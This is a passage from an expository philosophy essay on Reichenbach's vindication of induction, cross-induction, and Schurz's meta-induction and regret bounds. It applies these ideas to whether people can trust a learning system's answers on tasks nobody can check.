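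Reichenbach responded by replacing the mathematical limit with a practical one. A series has a practical limit if its frequency settles down, at least approximately, within the range that people can observe. If it does, the straight rule will find that limit. If it doesn't, the series is as useless to them as one with no limit at all. He compares using the rule to fishing in an unexplored part of the sea, where nobody knows whether there are fish, but someone who wants to catch some should cast the net. Switching to practical limits also eliminates the most extreme rivals, such as the rule that ignores the first million trials, though the one that adds 3/n survives. Briesen thinks the lack of a deadline is due more to the open-endedness of science than to any fault in induction. That is a fair answer as long as people can keep observing and revising.

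Briesen considers a different objection the most damaging. The argument assumes that no method of prediction can succeed where there are no limiting frequencies, but Paul Hertz (in 1936) and later Brian Skyrms pointed out that this is false. Suppose a series has one success, then two failures, four successes, eight failures, and so on, with each run twice as long as the last. The frequency of successes never settles, because it falls to one third by the end of every run of failures and climbs back to about two thirds by the end of every run of successes. Anyone who knows the pattern can still predict every event, and a clairvoyant could do so even in a series with no pattern.

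Reichenbach had replies to both cases. People can divide the patterned series into parts that do have limits, since the frequency of success is 1 within the odd-numbered runs and 0 within the even-numbered ones. The clairvoyant's correct and incorrect forecasts form their own series, and if the clairvoyant is reliable, this series has a high limiting frequency of correct forecasts. Reichenbach added that nobody could tell a real clairvoyant from an impostor without comparing the forecasts with later events, which means applying the straight rule to the clairvoyant's record.

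This shows that the straight rule is a good way to assess clairvoyants, but not that it is a good way to predict events. In a world where the clairvoyant succeeds, someone who applies the rule only to events may fail. Briesen observes that Reichenbach never addressed this gap.

Shaffer attributes to Salmon the milder objection that the argument assumes nature is either uniform or not, when uniformity comes in degrees. Shaffer restates the argument for worlds with every degree of uniformity and finds that its conclusion still holds. Reichenbach required only that some series have limits.

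### Applying the straight rule to methods

Schurz repairs Reichenbach's argument with meta-induction, which predicts events by combining the predictions of all available methods. Briesen proposes a simpler repair, closer to Reichenbach's own approach, in which people use the straight rule to find out which methods are reliable. He counts a method as reliable if the limiting frequency of its correct predictions is above some threshold, such as 0.8.

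The argument then runs as before. If a reliable method exists, its record has a limiting frequency above 0.8, and the straight rule will find that frequency in the long run. If no reliable method exists, no procedure will find one. The clairvoyant is no longer an exception, since a reliable clairvoyant has by definition a record with a limit. (A method whose accuracy wandered for ever between 81% and 99% would have no limit and so would not count as reliable, but Briesen shows how to loosen the definition to admit it.)

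In the second, empirical step, people apply the straight rule to the records of the methods they know. Briesen expects them to find that scientific induction has done better than clairvoyants and miracle healers. He argues that this is not circular, because a proof supports induction about methods, which in turn supports induction about events.

This repair fits the problem of trusting a learner rather well. People who cannot explain why a learner's inductive bias works are much like people listening to a clairvoyant. They have the learner's answers and its record, and Briesen's argument gives them a reason to judge it by that record without understanding the bias.

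Briesen concedes that his version still depends on the long run and still has rivals, which may do more harm here than before. Suppose a scientific method has been right in 7 of 10 predictions and a clairvoyant in 5 of 10. A rule that adds 3/n only to the records of clairvoyants, where n is the number of predictions, scores the clairvoyant at 0.8 and the scientific method at 0.7. The proof gives no reason to reject this rule, even though it now favours the clairvoyant, because it will estimate both frequencies correctly in the long run.

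### When nobody observes the outcomes

Each version of the argument relies on a continuing supply of outcomes to correct earlier posits. Suppose a learner answers an endless series of questions, getting every odd-numbered one right and every even-numbered one wrong, and people can check only the odd-numbered ones. The limiting frequency of correct answers is one half, but people see only correct answers, so the straight rule always gives an estimate of 1.

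Here a limit exists but the straight rule never converges to it, while someone who ignored the record and guessed one half would be right. Both parts of the vindication therefore fail. In Reichenbach's comparison, the doctor no longer knows that an operation is the only possible remedy. This is a bigger problem than late convergence, where more observations would eventually have corrected the estimate.

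One might apply the rule to each kind of question separately. It then works as Reichenbach said for the odd-numbered questions, but gives no estimate for the even-numbered ones, because there are no successes or failures to count.

Reichenbach discussed a similar case in his 1938 book *Experience and Prediction*. A physicist draws a curve through measured points and wants to know where it goes far outside their range. Reichenbach thought his argument justified drawing the curve between the points, where further measurements can correct it. He denied that the points alone could ever justify extending it far beyond them, and said that a physicist with nothing else to go on should admit ignorance. He argued that physicists who extrapolate successfully rely on facts of another kind. Einstein, for example, based his prediction that starlight would bend near the sun on a principle about gravitation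 and acceleration that drew on a much wider range of observations than the motions of the planets.

### Cross-induction and the melting of carbon

Reichenbach calls the simplest way of using other facts "cross-induction". In his example, chemists had melted almost every substance by heating it enough, but had not managed to melt carbon. We can arrange their observations in rows.

| Substance | Low heat | Moderate heat | High heat | Highest heat reached |
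|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | solid | liquid | liquid | liquid |
| Iron | solid | solid | liquid | liquid |
| Carbon | solid | solid | solid | solid |

Someone who applies the straight rule along the bottom row will posit that carbon never melts. But the other rows all end in "liquid", so someone who applies the rule down the table will posit that the carbon row does too, at a temperature existing furnaces can't reach. Chemists preferred the second posit, and Reichenbach thought they were right.

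He also gives a case with numbers. Someone picks an urn, draws four balls from it, returning each one, and gets three white balls. The straight rule gives a frequency of 3/4. Suppose, however, that there were twenty urns to pick from, all equally likely, and that a quarter of the balls are white in nineteen of them and three quarters in the other one. The chance of three white balls in four draws is 3/64 for each of the nineteen urns and 27/64 for the exceptional one. The probability that the person has the exceptional urn is therefore

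27 / (27 + 19 × 3) ≈ 0.32,

and the better posit is 1/4. What they know about the other urns outweighs what they have drawn from this one.

Cross-induction can support conclusions about cases that people have not observed, so it is natural to use it on tasks they cannot check. Suppose a learner translates inscriptions in twenty ancient scripts, scholars can read nineteen of them, and the learner is about 95% accurate in each of those nineteen. That is better evidence about the twentieth script than the same number of successes in a single script, because it shows that the learner's accuracy hardly varies between scripts.

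It is still evidence only about scripts that scholars can read. The proof for the straight rule guarantees convergence on the limiting frequency among rows whose final entries people can see. Likewise, the metals in the table had melting points that a furnace could reach, and carbon did not. Extending the result from those rows to the remaining one requires the premise that it belongs with the others, which the vindication does not provide.

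The premise turned out to be only partly right for carbon. At ordinary pressure, very hot carbon turns straight into vapour, and it melts only at roughly a hundred times that pressure. Chemists could discover this because better equipment eventually let them check carbon. Reichenbach accepted that every chain of cross-inductions ends in a blind posit at the highest level. People can correct that posit like any other while observation continues, but they cannot do so for a task that can never be checked.

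Reichenbach's rule was to count a case in the narrowest class that is large enough to give reliable statistics. For an uncheckable task, the class of uncheckable tasks is narrower and more relevant than the class of all tasks, but there are no statistics for it. His rule therefore selects the wider class, in which every scored case was checkable. Normally people would use the wider class only until they had scored enough cases of the narrower kind, but they cannot score uncheckable tasks.

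Some cross-inductions have independent support for the premise that the cases belong together. Before Newton, experiments with falling bodies supported Galileo's law, and observations of the planets supported Kepler's. Newton found one formula that fitted both sets of observations, and Reichenbach argued that each set then also supported the other law. A well-tested account of how a learner arrives at its answers might connect checkable and uncheckable tasks in a similar way. But Newton could compare his formula with observations of both kinds, whereas people would have to test their account of the learner without scoring any of its answers on the uncheckable tasks.

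### The cubical world

Reichenbach also makes an argument about things that people can never see. He imagines that all of humanity lives inside an enormous cube with walls of translucent white cloth and cannot leave it. The sun casts the shadows of birds outside onto the ceiling, and mirrors outside cast a second shadow of each bird onto one of the walls. The inhabitants see only the shadows. Eventually one of them notices that each shadow on the ceiling has a partner on the wall, and that when one ceiling shadow pecks another, their partners do the same. He concludes that there are animals outside the cube, each causing a pair of shadows.

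The story was part of Reichenbach's case against the logical positivists, who held that a statement is meaningful only if observation could verify it conclusively. Positivists would treat statements about the birds as shorthand for statements about the shadows. According to Salmon's *Ornithology in a Cubical World* (1999), the foundation of Reichenbach's case is his thoroughgoing use of probability. If evidence can make a statement probable without verifying it, a statement about the birds can mean more than any statement about the shadows. By the same reasoning, an answer that nobody will ever check can be true or false, and there can be evidence for or against it, though this does not yet settle how probable the answer is.

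Sober (2011), in *Reichenbach's cubical universe and the problem of the external world*, finds in Reichenbach's text two different arguments for external objects. The first relies on the Law of Likelihood, the principle that evidence favours whichever hypothesis made it more probable. Suppose a shadow on the ceiling pecks at five moments, and its counterpart on the wall pecks a tenth of the time. The chance that the wall shadow pecks at all five moments is 1 in 100,000 if the two are unconnected, but close to 1 if one bird causes both.

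However, the match is just as probable if there are no birds and the ceiling shadows somehow control the ones on the wall, so we cannot use the likelihoods to choose between this hypothesis and the birds. Reichenbach then endorses an argument that, as Sober points out, involves prior probabilities, meaning the probabilities of the hypotheses before the match is considered. Reichenbach bases them on life inside the cube, where matching shadows have come from a third object that casts both.

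This is another cross-induction, from shadows whose causes the inhabitants have seen to shadows whose causes they will never see. It assumes that shadows arise in the same way on both sides of the cloth. The inhabitants may well be right to believe this, but the vindication of the straight rule does not give them a reason to, because they will never observe a series of birds that would let them correct a mistake.

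Sober tries to strengthen this step with more recent ideas about causation and intervention. An intervention changes one thing without disturbing anything else that could affect the result. If an inhabitant points a lamp at the ceiling and erases one of the shadows there, and its partner on the wall keeps moving as before, then the ceiling shadow was not controlling the wall shadow. Such an experiment can partly replace the prior probabilities in Reichenbach's argument. It still supports the inference to the birds only if a lasting correlation must have a cause of some familiar kind, which is a substantive claim about the world. Measurements on entangled particles show correlations that, on standard assumptions, no ordinary common cause can explain.

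The answers that learners give to uncheckable questions resemble the shadows. Suppose that two learners answer questions that each have a hundred possible answers, and that they agree on 90% of the questions nobody can check. If they were guessing independently, they would agree on about 1%, so something must connect them. Both may have found the truth, or both may have trained on texts that contain the same mistakes, and either would explain the agreement equally well. People could retrain one learner on different texts, and if the agreement persisted, the original texts would not be the whole explanation.

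The learners might still share an inductive bias that leads them to the same wrong answers. To judge how likely this is, people need to know how often learners that agree in this way are right. Reichenbach treats probability as a frequency, and people can observe this frequency only on tasks they can check.

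## What meta-induction guarantees

Reichenbach saw that people could use the straight rule to assess clairvoyants, but he never showed that someone who assesses methods this way will also predict events well. Schurz's argument for meta-induction fills this gap with theorems from computer science about prediction with expert advice, the problem of combining forecasts from several sources without knowing in advance which source is good.

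### The prediction game

The theorems concern a game played in rounds. Suppose a forecaster must predict tomorrow's weather, with 1 for rain and 0 for a dry day. The forecaster has access to a pool of m methods, such as a weather service, an almanac and a clairvoyant. Each round has four steps.

1. Every method in the pool announces a prediction, which is a number from 0 to 1.
2. The forecaster sees these predictions and announces one of their own.
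3. Everyone learns what the weather was.
4. A loss function measures how bad each prediction was, and each player adds the result to a running total.

The simplest loss function is absolute loss, the distance between the prediction and the event. A prediction of 0.7 then has a loss of 0.3 if it rains and 0.7 if it doesn't. The forecaster's regret is their total loss minus the total loss of whichever method in the pool turns out to be best. The theorems hold however the events are produced. The weather may follow a pattern, be random, or be controlled by an opponent who knows the forecaster's rule.

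Many other tasks fit this form. *Adaptive algorithms for meta-induction* gives the example of labelling images, where each round presents a new image and the event is its correct label. In *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, Sterkenburg grants that the game leaves out scientists' work of proposing hypotheses and theories, but he thinks the game is general enough for its results to matter.

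A forecaster's rule is access-optimal if, in the long run and on every possible sequence of events, it does at least as well as any method whose predictions are available. No rule could do as well as every conceivable method. For any rule that predicts rain or no rain from past weather, there is a possible sequence in which the weather always does the opposite of what the rule predicts, and some other method predicts that sequence perfectly. But if that other method's predictions are available, the forecaster can start copying them. Schurz argues that unavailable methods are irrelevant, since nobody could have used them.

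The guarantee is therefore relative to the pool. An access-optimal forecaster with a pool of bad methods may also predict badly, and Schurz recommends meta-induction only as an addition to a toolbox of competent methods.

### Why copying the leader fails

The most obvious meta-inductive rule is to copy whichever method has the best record so far. Suppose a forecaster has two methods to copy, one that always predicts rain and one that never does, and copies the first when they are tied. On day 1 they are tied, so the forecaster predicts rain, and the day is dry. The second method now leads, so the forecaster predicts a dry day, and it rains. The methods are tied again, and if dry and wet days continue to alternate, the forecaster will be wrong every day, even though each method is right every other day.

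A larger pool can make the failure worse. Suppose there are ten methods, and each day the one the forecaster copies is wrong while the other nine are right. If the failures are spread evenly, each method is right 90% of the time, but the forecaster is never right. Schurz compares this to a stock market in a bubble. Waiting for a clear lead before switching doesn't help, because the methods' success rates can swing by more than that lead. Schurz shows that no rule that copies one method at a time is access-optimal.

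Copying the leader works well if one method eventually keeps the lead. When the methods' losses are independent random draws from fixed distributions, *Adaptive algorithms for meta-induction* reports that the copier's regret stays below a constant however long the game lasts. But a justification that must hold for every sequence can't depend on one method eventually keeping the lead.

### Weighting methods by their attractivity

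The remedy is to average the methods' predictions, giving more weight to methods with better records. Schurz calls a method's advantage over the forecaster its attractivity, which is the forecaster's total loss so far minus the method's. The attractivity-weighted rule bases the weights on this difference.

1. Compute each method's attractivity, and replace negative values with zero.
2. Divide each value by the sum of them all, so that the weights add up to 1.
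3. Predict the weighted average of the methods' predictions. If all the values are zero, as on the first day, use equal weights.

With the two constant methods and alternating weather, this rule gives the following predictions of rain.

| Day | Weather | Copying the leader | Attractivity-weighted | Loss of the weighted rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dry | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | wet | 0 | 0 | 1 |
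| 3 | dry | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | wet | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | dry | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 6 | wet | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 7 | dry | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 8 | wet | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

After eight days the copier has lost 8, the weighted rule 5.45, and each constant method 4. The weighted rule made the same mistake as the copier on days 2 and 4, but its predictions are moving towards 0.5, where it would lose no more per day than the constant methods.

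A short proof shows that, on any sequence, this rule's average loss in the long run is no higher than that of the best method in the pool. The proof assumes that losses lie between 0 and 1 and that the loss function is convex, which means that the loss of an average prediction is never greater than the average of the losses. Let Rᵢ be method i's attractivity before some round, with negative values set to zero, and let dᵢ be the forecaster's loss in that round minus the method's. The forecaster weights the methods in proportion to Rᵢ, so convexity implies that ΣRᵢdᵢ, summed over the pool, is at most zero.

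Now consider the sum of the squares Rᵢ². After the round, each square is at most (Rᵢ + dᵢ)², so the sum has grown by at most

2ΣRᵢdᵢ + Σdᵢ² ≤ 0 + m.

After n rounds the sum is at most mn, so no attractivity exceeds √(mn). Dividing by n shows that the forecaster's regret per round is at most √(m/n), which approaches zero as the game continues. Informally, the forecaster can predict badly in a round only if the methods with most of the weight also predict badly, and those methods then lose their advantage.

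Not every weighting by past success works. Suppose a forecaster weights two methods by their success rates, and one method is always right while the other is right half the time. The weights settle at 2/3 and 1/3. Whenever the worse method is wrong, the weighted average is off by 1/3, so the forecaster keeps losing an average of about 1/6 per round. The attractivity-weighted rule would drop the worse method once it had fallen behind the forecaster.

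### Exponential weights and the size of the pool

The bound √(m/n) is poor for large pools. With a million methods and 10,000 rounds it equals 10, although no method can lose more than 1 per round. The exponentially weighted rule does much better. It gives each method a weight proportional to

exp(−η × total loss so far),

where η, the learning rate, determines how quickly a worse record reduces a method's weight. Before round n + 1, the rule sets η to √(8 ln m/(n + 1)), where ln is the natural logarithm, so differences of a given size matter less as the game goes on. The prediction is again the weighted average.

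For convex losses between 0 and 1, the regret per round is at most a constant times √(ln m/n). The constant is √2 + 1/√8, or about 1.768. *In Search for Optimal Methods* (Schurz 2023) gives it as 1.77, and Schurz's earlier lectures gave 1.78. For 100 methods and 10,000 rounds, the two rules compare as follows.

| Rule | Bound per round | Value | Total over 10,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attractivity-weighted | √(m/n) | 0.10 | 1,000 |
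| Exponentially weighted | 1.77 √(ln m/n) | 0.038 | about 380 |

If the best of the hundred methods has lost 0.20 per round, the exponentially weighted forecaster has lost at most about 0.24, whatever the events were. With a million methods, the bound on its extra loss per round relative to the best method rises only to about 0.066. A forecaster who knows the number of rounds in advance can use a fixed learning rate to get a bound of √(ln m/2n), or about 0.015 for the hundred methods. According to *Adaptive algorithms for meta-induction*, that bound cannot be improved in general.

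A forecaster can do better when the best method's losses are small. The Prod algorithm, from the same paper, multiplies a method's weight by 1 − η × loss after each round, and its regret bound depends on the sum of the best method's squared losses. If the best of a hundred methods loses 1 on a hundred rounds and nothing on the other 9,900, a suitably tuned version of Prod has a total regret of at most about 43.

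Reichenbach's argument faced the objection that rules with absurd early estimates converge as surely as the straight rule. Sterkenburg points out that access-optimality alone faces the same objection. A forecaster could predict anything for the first million rounds, switch to meta-induction, and still do as well as the best method in the long run. The regret bounds rule out such a forecaster because they apply after every round.

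### A three-line proof for probabilities

The strongest bound also has the simplest proof. Suppose each method gives a probability of rain, and its loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual outcome. A method that gave rain a probability of 0.8 loses 0.22 if it rains and 1.61 if it doesn't.

Let y be the weather over n days, and let Pᵢ(y) be the product of the probabilities that method i gave to each day's actual weather. Since the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, the method's total loss is −ln Pᵢ(y). The forecaster uses a Bayesian mixture, which starts with a probability of 1/m for each method and updates these by Bayes's rule. The probability that the mixture gives to the whole sequence is M(y) = (1/m)ΣPᵢ(y). Because no term in this sum is negative, M(y) is at least (1/m)Pᵢ(y) for any single method, and so

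Loss(M) = −ln M(y)
≤ −ln[(1/m)Pᵢ(y)]
= ln m + Loss(Pᵢ).

The total regret is therefore never more than ln m, and the regret per round is at most (ln m)/n. For 100 methods the total is at most 4.6, whether the game lasts ten rounds or ten million. (This figure is not directly comparable with the others, since logarithmic loss has no upper limit.)

The Bayesian mixture is the exponentially weighted rule with η = 1, because Bayes's rule weights a method by Pᵢ(y), which equals exp(−total loss). The proof does not assume that any method in the pool is correct, so the initial probabilities need not express beliefs about which one is. If they are unequal, ln(1/w) replaces ln m, where w is the method's initial weight. Someone who gives a clairvoyant an initial weight of one in a thousand will have a total loss at most 6.9 greater than the clairvoyant's, even if the clairvoyant is perfect.

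Sterkenburg notes that bounds which shrink in proportion to 1/n are also available for squared loss, but not for absolute loss.

### Yes-or-no predictions

All these rules depend on averaging, and some predictions cannot be averaged. A forecaster who must say either "rain" or "no rain" cannot say 0.6, and two translations of a sentence cannot be averaged to produce another translation.

No rule for making single yes-or-no predictions is access-optimal, even with a pool of two methods. Suppose a forecaster follows such a rule and the weather always does the opposite of what the forecaster predicts. The forecaster is wrong every day, but because every day is either wet or dry, one of the two constant methods (always predicting wet or always predicting dry) has been right at least half the time. The same is true of a weighted vote, in which the forecaster gives whichever answer has more weight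 behind it.

A weighted vote still has a useful guarantee when the best method is very good. If each mistake halves a method's weight, the vote makes at most about 2.4 times as many mistakes as the best method, plus 3.5 ln m, where m is the number of methods. With a hundred methods, if the best makes 10 mistakes, the vote makes at most 40. *Adaptive algorithms for meta-induction* claims that a suitable choice of discount also gives the vote a regret as small as that of the averaging rules. That cannot be true in general, given the argument about opposite weather. For any discount, the bound is at least twice the best method's number of mistakes, so it is no help if the best method is wrong half the time.

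One fix is to randomize. If methods with 60% of the weight predict rain, the forecaster says "rain" with probability 0.6. The forecaster's expected loss obeys the same bound, even for losses that are not convex. But the bound holds only if the weather doesn't depend on the random choice. Schurz considers this assumption unacceptable in a solution to Hume's problem, because it rules out an opponent who sees the choice before deciding on the event.

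He proposes a group of forecasters instead. If the averaging rule gives 0.6, six of ten forecasters say "rain" and four say "no rain". The group's average loss is the averaging rule's loss plus a rounding error of at most 1/(2k) for k forecasters, which is 0.05 for ten and 0.005 for a hundred. The guarantee then holds against every sequence, but only for the group's average. Schurz adds that if the members share their gains, each gets the average. Sharing is possible with bets on the weather, but it doesn't help someone who has a single decision to make, such as whether to operate on a patient. Sterkenburg thinks it simpler and more general to let one forecaster announce probabilities.

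### Pools that grow

The bounds above assume a fixed, finite pool of methods. Eckhart Arnold objected in 2010 that access-optimality is not generally achievable for infinite pools. Sterkenburg (2022), in *The Metainductive Justification of Induction*, argues that Schurz needs a form of optimality that can handle an expanding pool. People keep inventing new methods, so a guarantee that covers only the old ones would soon be out of date.

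Schurz replies that people have finite cognitive resources, so they can never consult infinitely many methods at once. He also extends the theorem to growing pools of methods. A newcomer has no record for the rounds it missed, and comparing its recent results with other methods' whole records would be unfair, since the earlier rounds might have been harder. The forecaster therefore assigns the newcomer the forecaster's own losses for those rounds. The exponential bound then holds with m replaced by m(n), the number of methods that have joined by round n.

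Schurz states that the bound shrinks to zero if m(n) grows more slowly than exponentially, which he expresses as m(n)/eⁿ tending to zero. That condition is too weak. If the pool grows as e^(n/2), the ratio tends to zero, but ln m(n)/n stays at 1/2 and the bound stays at 1.25, which is uninformative when losses lie between 0 and 1. The bound vanishes only if ln m(n)/n tends to zero, as it does for a pool of n² methods. If the pool doubles every thousand rounds, the bound settles at about 0.05, which is tolerable.

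The guarantee is also weaker per round for methods that join late. Suppose the hundredth method joins at round 9,000 and the game reaches round 10,000. The forecaster's regret relative to it is at most 380, as for any other method, but all of that regret could have built up over the last 1,000 rounds. The forecaster might therefore have lost as much as 0.38 more per round than the new method since it joined.

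Schurz's reply to Arnold and Sterkenburg, *Metainduction over Unboundedly Many Prediction Methods* (2022), also covers infinite pools in which the number of groups of methods that differ in their predictions grows more slowly than the number of rounds. A further extension covers methods that resemble Goodman's "grue" by predicting one way until some date and another way afterwards. There are far too many to track individually, so a variant of the exponential rule tracks only the basic methods. It still does as well in the long run as any combination of them whose number of switches grows more slowly than n. Schurz assumes that the basic methods use ordinary predicates such as "green" and leaves the choice of language as a separate problem. *Identification and Indetermination in the Meta-Inductive Approach to Induction* still lists expanding pools and non-convex losses among the serious challenges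 to his argument.

### How the bounds fit with no-free-lunch theorems

The no-free-lunch theorems, under which all rules have the same average loss, are compatible with regret bounds that hold on every sequence, although the two seem to conflict. The three bowls of oatmeal, with their eight possible histories, show how both can be true. The pool contains "always tasty" and "never tasty", and predictions are numbers from 0 to 1 with absolute loss. The table gives each rule's total loss, with T for a tasty bowl and N for any other.

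| History | Better constant method | Always tasty | Attractivity-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| TTN | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| TNT | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| TNN | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| NTT | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| NTN | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| NNT | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| NNN | 0 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.75 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

"Always tasty" and the weighted rule have the same average loss over histories, as the no-free-lunch theorems require. But the weighted rule never loses more than 1 beyond the better constant method, while "always tasty" can lose 3 more. A regret bound limits the largest such gap, which can differ between rules with the same average loss. (No one could follow the better constant method as a rule, because choosing it requires knowing the whole history in advance.)

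### The dispute between Wolpert and Schurz

Wolpert accepts that such bounds are possible. He calls them head-to-head results because they compare methods on the same sequence, whereas his theorems compare averages calculated separately for each method. His best argument is that a head-to-head advantage is no reason to choose meta-induction. On the usual Bayesian account, a rational person picks the option with the lowest expected loss, which depends only on that option's loss on each sequence and the probability of each sequence. Regret, which measures how much better another method would have done on the same sequence, is not part of the calculation.

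He also challenges the claim that meta-induction succeeds if any method does. Cross-validation picks the learner that performs best on held-out data, and anti-cross-validation picks the one that performs worst. Suppose they choose between two learners, one that predicts whichever yes-or-no answer has been more common in the data and one that predicts the other answer. The learners always disagree, so one selection procedure is right exactly when the other is wrong. If the true function is constant, anti-cross-validation is always wrong. By the no-free-lunch theorems, it must therefore do better than chance under some other prior, and cross-validation does worse than chance under that prior. So a method can fail in circumstances where its opposite succeeds.

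In *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, Schurz (2023) answers that the meta-inductive method cannot see its rival's predictions in this contest. If anti-cross-validation joins the pool, the meta-inductivist will eventually do as well as anti-cross-validation wherever that is the best method available. This reply is correct about access-optimality, but it implies that success depends on which methods are in the pool.

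Schurz's main reply is that the equality of averages depends on a prior that gives every sequence the same probability. Over infinite sequences, this prior amounts to tossing a fair coin for each event. It gives probability zero to the set of all sequences in which rain has a long-run frequency other than 50%, such as 70%. Schurz observes that it also gives probability zero to the set of sequences in which meta-induction does better than the methods it dominates, which are those it never does worse than in the long run and sometimes beats. There are uncountably many such sequences, and he argues that intelligent methods have a chance only in these, so nobody should exclude them from the start.

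Wolpert had tried to block this reply with his theorem that averages over all priors instead of over all sequences. Schurz objects that weighting all priors equally is itself a uniform prior at a higher level. His objection applies to Wolpert's theorem, which averages over all priors on whole sequences. By symmetry, that average gives every sequence the same probability, and someone who adopted it could not learn from experience. Schurz's illustration is misleading, however. He uses a coin whose possible biases are all equally likely, so that the probability of heads on the first toss is 1/2. Someone with this prior would still come to expect more heads after seeing many of them.

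Schurz admits that his case is harder to make for the short run, because meta-induction always risks some regret there. He defends it on the grounds that it combines high success in regular environments with protection against heavy losses in hostile ones.

Wolpert and Schurz also misunderstand each other on two points, neither of which affects their main disagreement. Wolpert criticizes Schurz for favouring a uniform prior over frequencies, but Schurz denies ever having favoured one. Wolpert also introduces meta-induction with a rule that copies the leader, and says that this rule will not often have large regret, whatever the sequences. The alternating weather is a counterexample, and Schurz notes that such rules are not universally optimal.

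Wolpert is right that a regret bound does not lower anyone's expected loss. A person who can justify a prior should use it, and another method may then have a lower expected loss than meta-induction. But Hume's problem is that nobody seems able to justify a prior without assuming what they want to prove. For someone who cannot justify a prior, a guarantee that holds on every sequence is a reason to hedge, and the table shows that with absolute loss, hedging does not raise the average loss even if every history counts equally. The guarantee is not a reason to expect good predictions, and Schurz does not claim that it is.

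### The losses that the forecaster must observe

The bounds hold for every sequence of events, but they all assume that the forecaster observes the losses. Attractivities are differences between observed losses, and the proof of the first bound works only because the forecaster uses the actual attractivities as weights. The exponential rule also needs each method's total loss, and the Bayesian mixture updates on what happened. Randomizing or using a group changes how the forecaster turns weights into predictions, but the weights still come from past losses. Giving a newcomer credit for earlier rounds also requires knowing the forecaster's own losses.

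*Adaptive algorithms for meta-induction* assumes that the learner observes every method's prediction and loss in every round. In the weather game, this happens in the third step, when everyone learns whether it rained. Schurz likewise assumes that people can reliably record past observations.

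## From an optimal strategy to trust in one learner

The regret bounds protect a forecaster who weights many methods and adjusts the weights as results come in. People who use an AI system must usually decide instead whether to accept the answers of one particular learner. No theorem limits how badly that learner might do in future. If it began to fail, a meta-inductive forecaster would shift weight to other methods, but someone who had decided to trust the learner would keep accepting its wrong answers.

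### From meta-induction back to induction

Schurz (2024) faces a similar gap in *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations*. His theorems are about meta-induction, but Hume's problem concerns ordinary induction about events, which he calls object-induction. Object-induction includes the straight rule and more elaborate methods that draw on scientific theories. Schurz closes the gap with a second step that depends on an observation. The whole argument runs as follows.

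1. People are justified in following a suitable meta-inductive strategy, because it is access-optimal.
2. So far, object-inductive methods have predicted better than the available non-inductive methods, such as guessing or clairvoyance.
3. The meta-inductive strategy therefore favours object-induction.
4. So people are justified in continuing to favour object-induction.

The second premise is a track record. Schurz uses meta-induction to draw conclusions about the future from that record, and he justifies meta-induction by a proof, so his argument is not circular. His conclusion still depends on past results, and if clairvoyants had the better record, the same argument would favour them.

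We can replace object-induction with a learner in this argument. Sterkenburg points out that the argument uses only the past success of science, so philosophers can accept it without agreeing on what scientific method is. Schurz requires only that people have access to a method's predictions. As in Briesen's version, they therefore need not understand the learner's inductive bias. If the learner has predicted better than anything else they could have used, they are justified in favouring its predictions.

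### How large the lead must be

One of Sterkenburg's two qualifications concerns the word "favour". A method can have more weight than any other and still have little influence, because the others may together outweigh it. People who are justified in following the weighted prediction are justified in following the learner's own prediction only if the two approximately coincide. They can be sure of that only if the learner has nearly all the weight.

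The exponentially weighted rule shows how large a lead this takes. Suppose a pool contains a learner and 99 rivals, and each wrong answer adds 1 to the loss. The rivals have all made the same number of mistakes, and the learner has made fewer. After 10,000 rounds the learning rate is about 0.061, and the learner's share of the weight is as follows.

| Fewer mistakes than each rival | Difference in accuracy | Learner's share of the weight |
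|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1% |
| 10 | 0.1 points | 2% |
| 50 | 0.5 points | 17% |
| 100 | 1 point | 81% |
| 150 | 1.5 points | 99% |

If the learner has made 50 fewer mistakes than each of its 99 rivals, and it predicts a dry day while they all predict rain, the weighted prediction is 0.83 for rain, which goes against the best method in the pool.

A learner with an excellent record therefore gets most of the weight only if it has a large enough lead over its rivals. A learner that was right 99.5% of the time gets 99% of the weight if its rivals were right 98% of the time, but only 2% if they were right 99.4% of the time. Sterkenburg leaves open whether science has had a large enough lead over its competitors. For a learner, people can calculate this from its scores and its rivals' scores.

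Leads also take longer to build than Schurz suggests. He considers a random event with a probability of 0.7 and compares the straight rule with a rival that is off by 0.2 on 40% of rounds and otherwise makes the same forecasts. With 100 methods in the pool and squared loss, he calculates that after 1,000 rounds the straight rule has at least 11,638 times the rival's weight. His proof uses 0.124 as the extra expected loss from a forecast that is off by 0.2, but the correct figure is 0.2² = 0.04. With 0.04, the ratio is about 18. If all 99 rivals were like this one, the straight rule would have less than a fifth of the total weight.

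### Following a learner for now

Sterkenburg also notes that the argument justifies following object-induction only for now. Object-induction is not itself access-optimal, and its lead so far doesn't guarantee that it will stay ahead. A large lead provides some margin. A learner 150 mistakes ahead would keep at least half the weight for the next 70 rounds, even if it were wrong and every rival right in all of them. But nobody is justified in deciding today to follow object-induction for ever. Sterkenburg still thinks that a justification for now would be an important result, since people mostly want to know whether to follow science or one of its competitors at present.

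Schurz distinguishes two meanings of "for now". The first is that the justification depends on present evidence and could be overturned by future evidence. He accepts this and compares it to the provisional support for a scientific theory. The second is that the justification covers only the next event. He considers this a more serious challenge, because players in the standard prediction game predict only the next event, whereas people also want to believe general claims.

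Schurz answers by extending the game so that methods compete to predict events far ahead. People need not wait for the results, because they can test the methods on events from the distant past, such as the ice ages, which have occurred about every 100,000 years. This works only if nobody used knowledge of those events to design the methods. Schurz then checks whether the weighted forecasts are exchangeable, meaning that they depend on how often an outcome has occurred and not on when. He argues that if the forecasts are approximately exchangeable in many games, over varied sequences and intervals, people are justified in believing a general claim about how frequent the outcome is.

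The pool must also contain methods that would expose a false generalization. Suppose the chance of a tornado in any season will jump from 0.1 to 0.9 fifty seasons from now. The straight rule keeps forecasting about 0.1, which works for the next few seasons and fails badly after the jump. If the pool includes a method that always gives tornadoes a high probability, it will do better in the games about distant seasons. The weighted forecasts for near and distant seasons will then differ, and people will see that the frequency is not constant.

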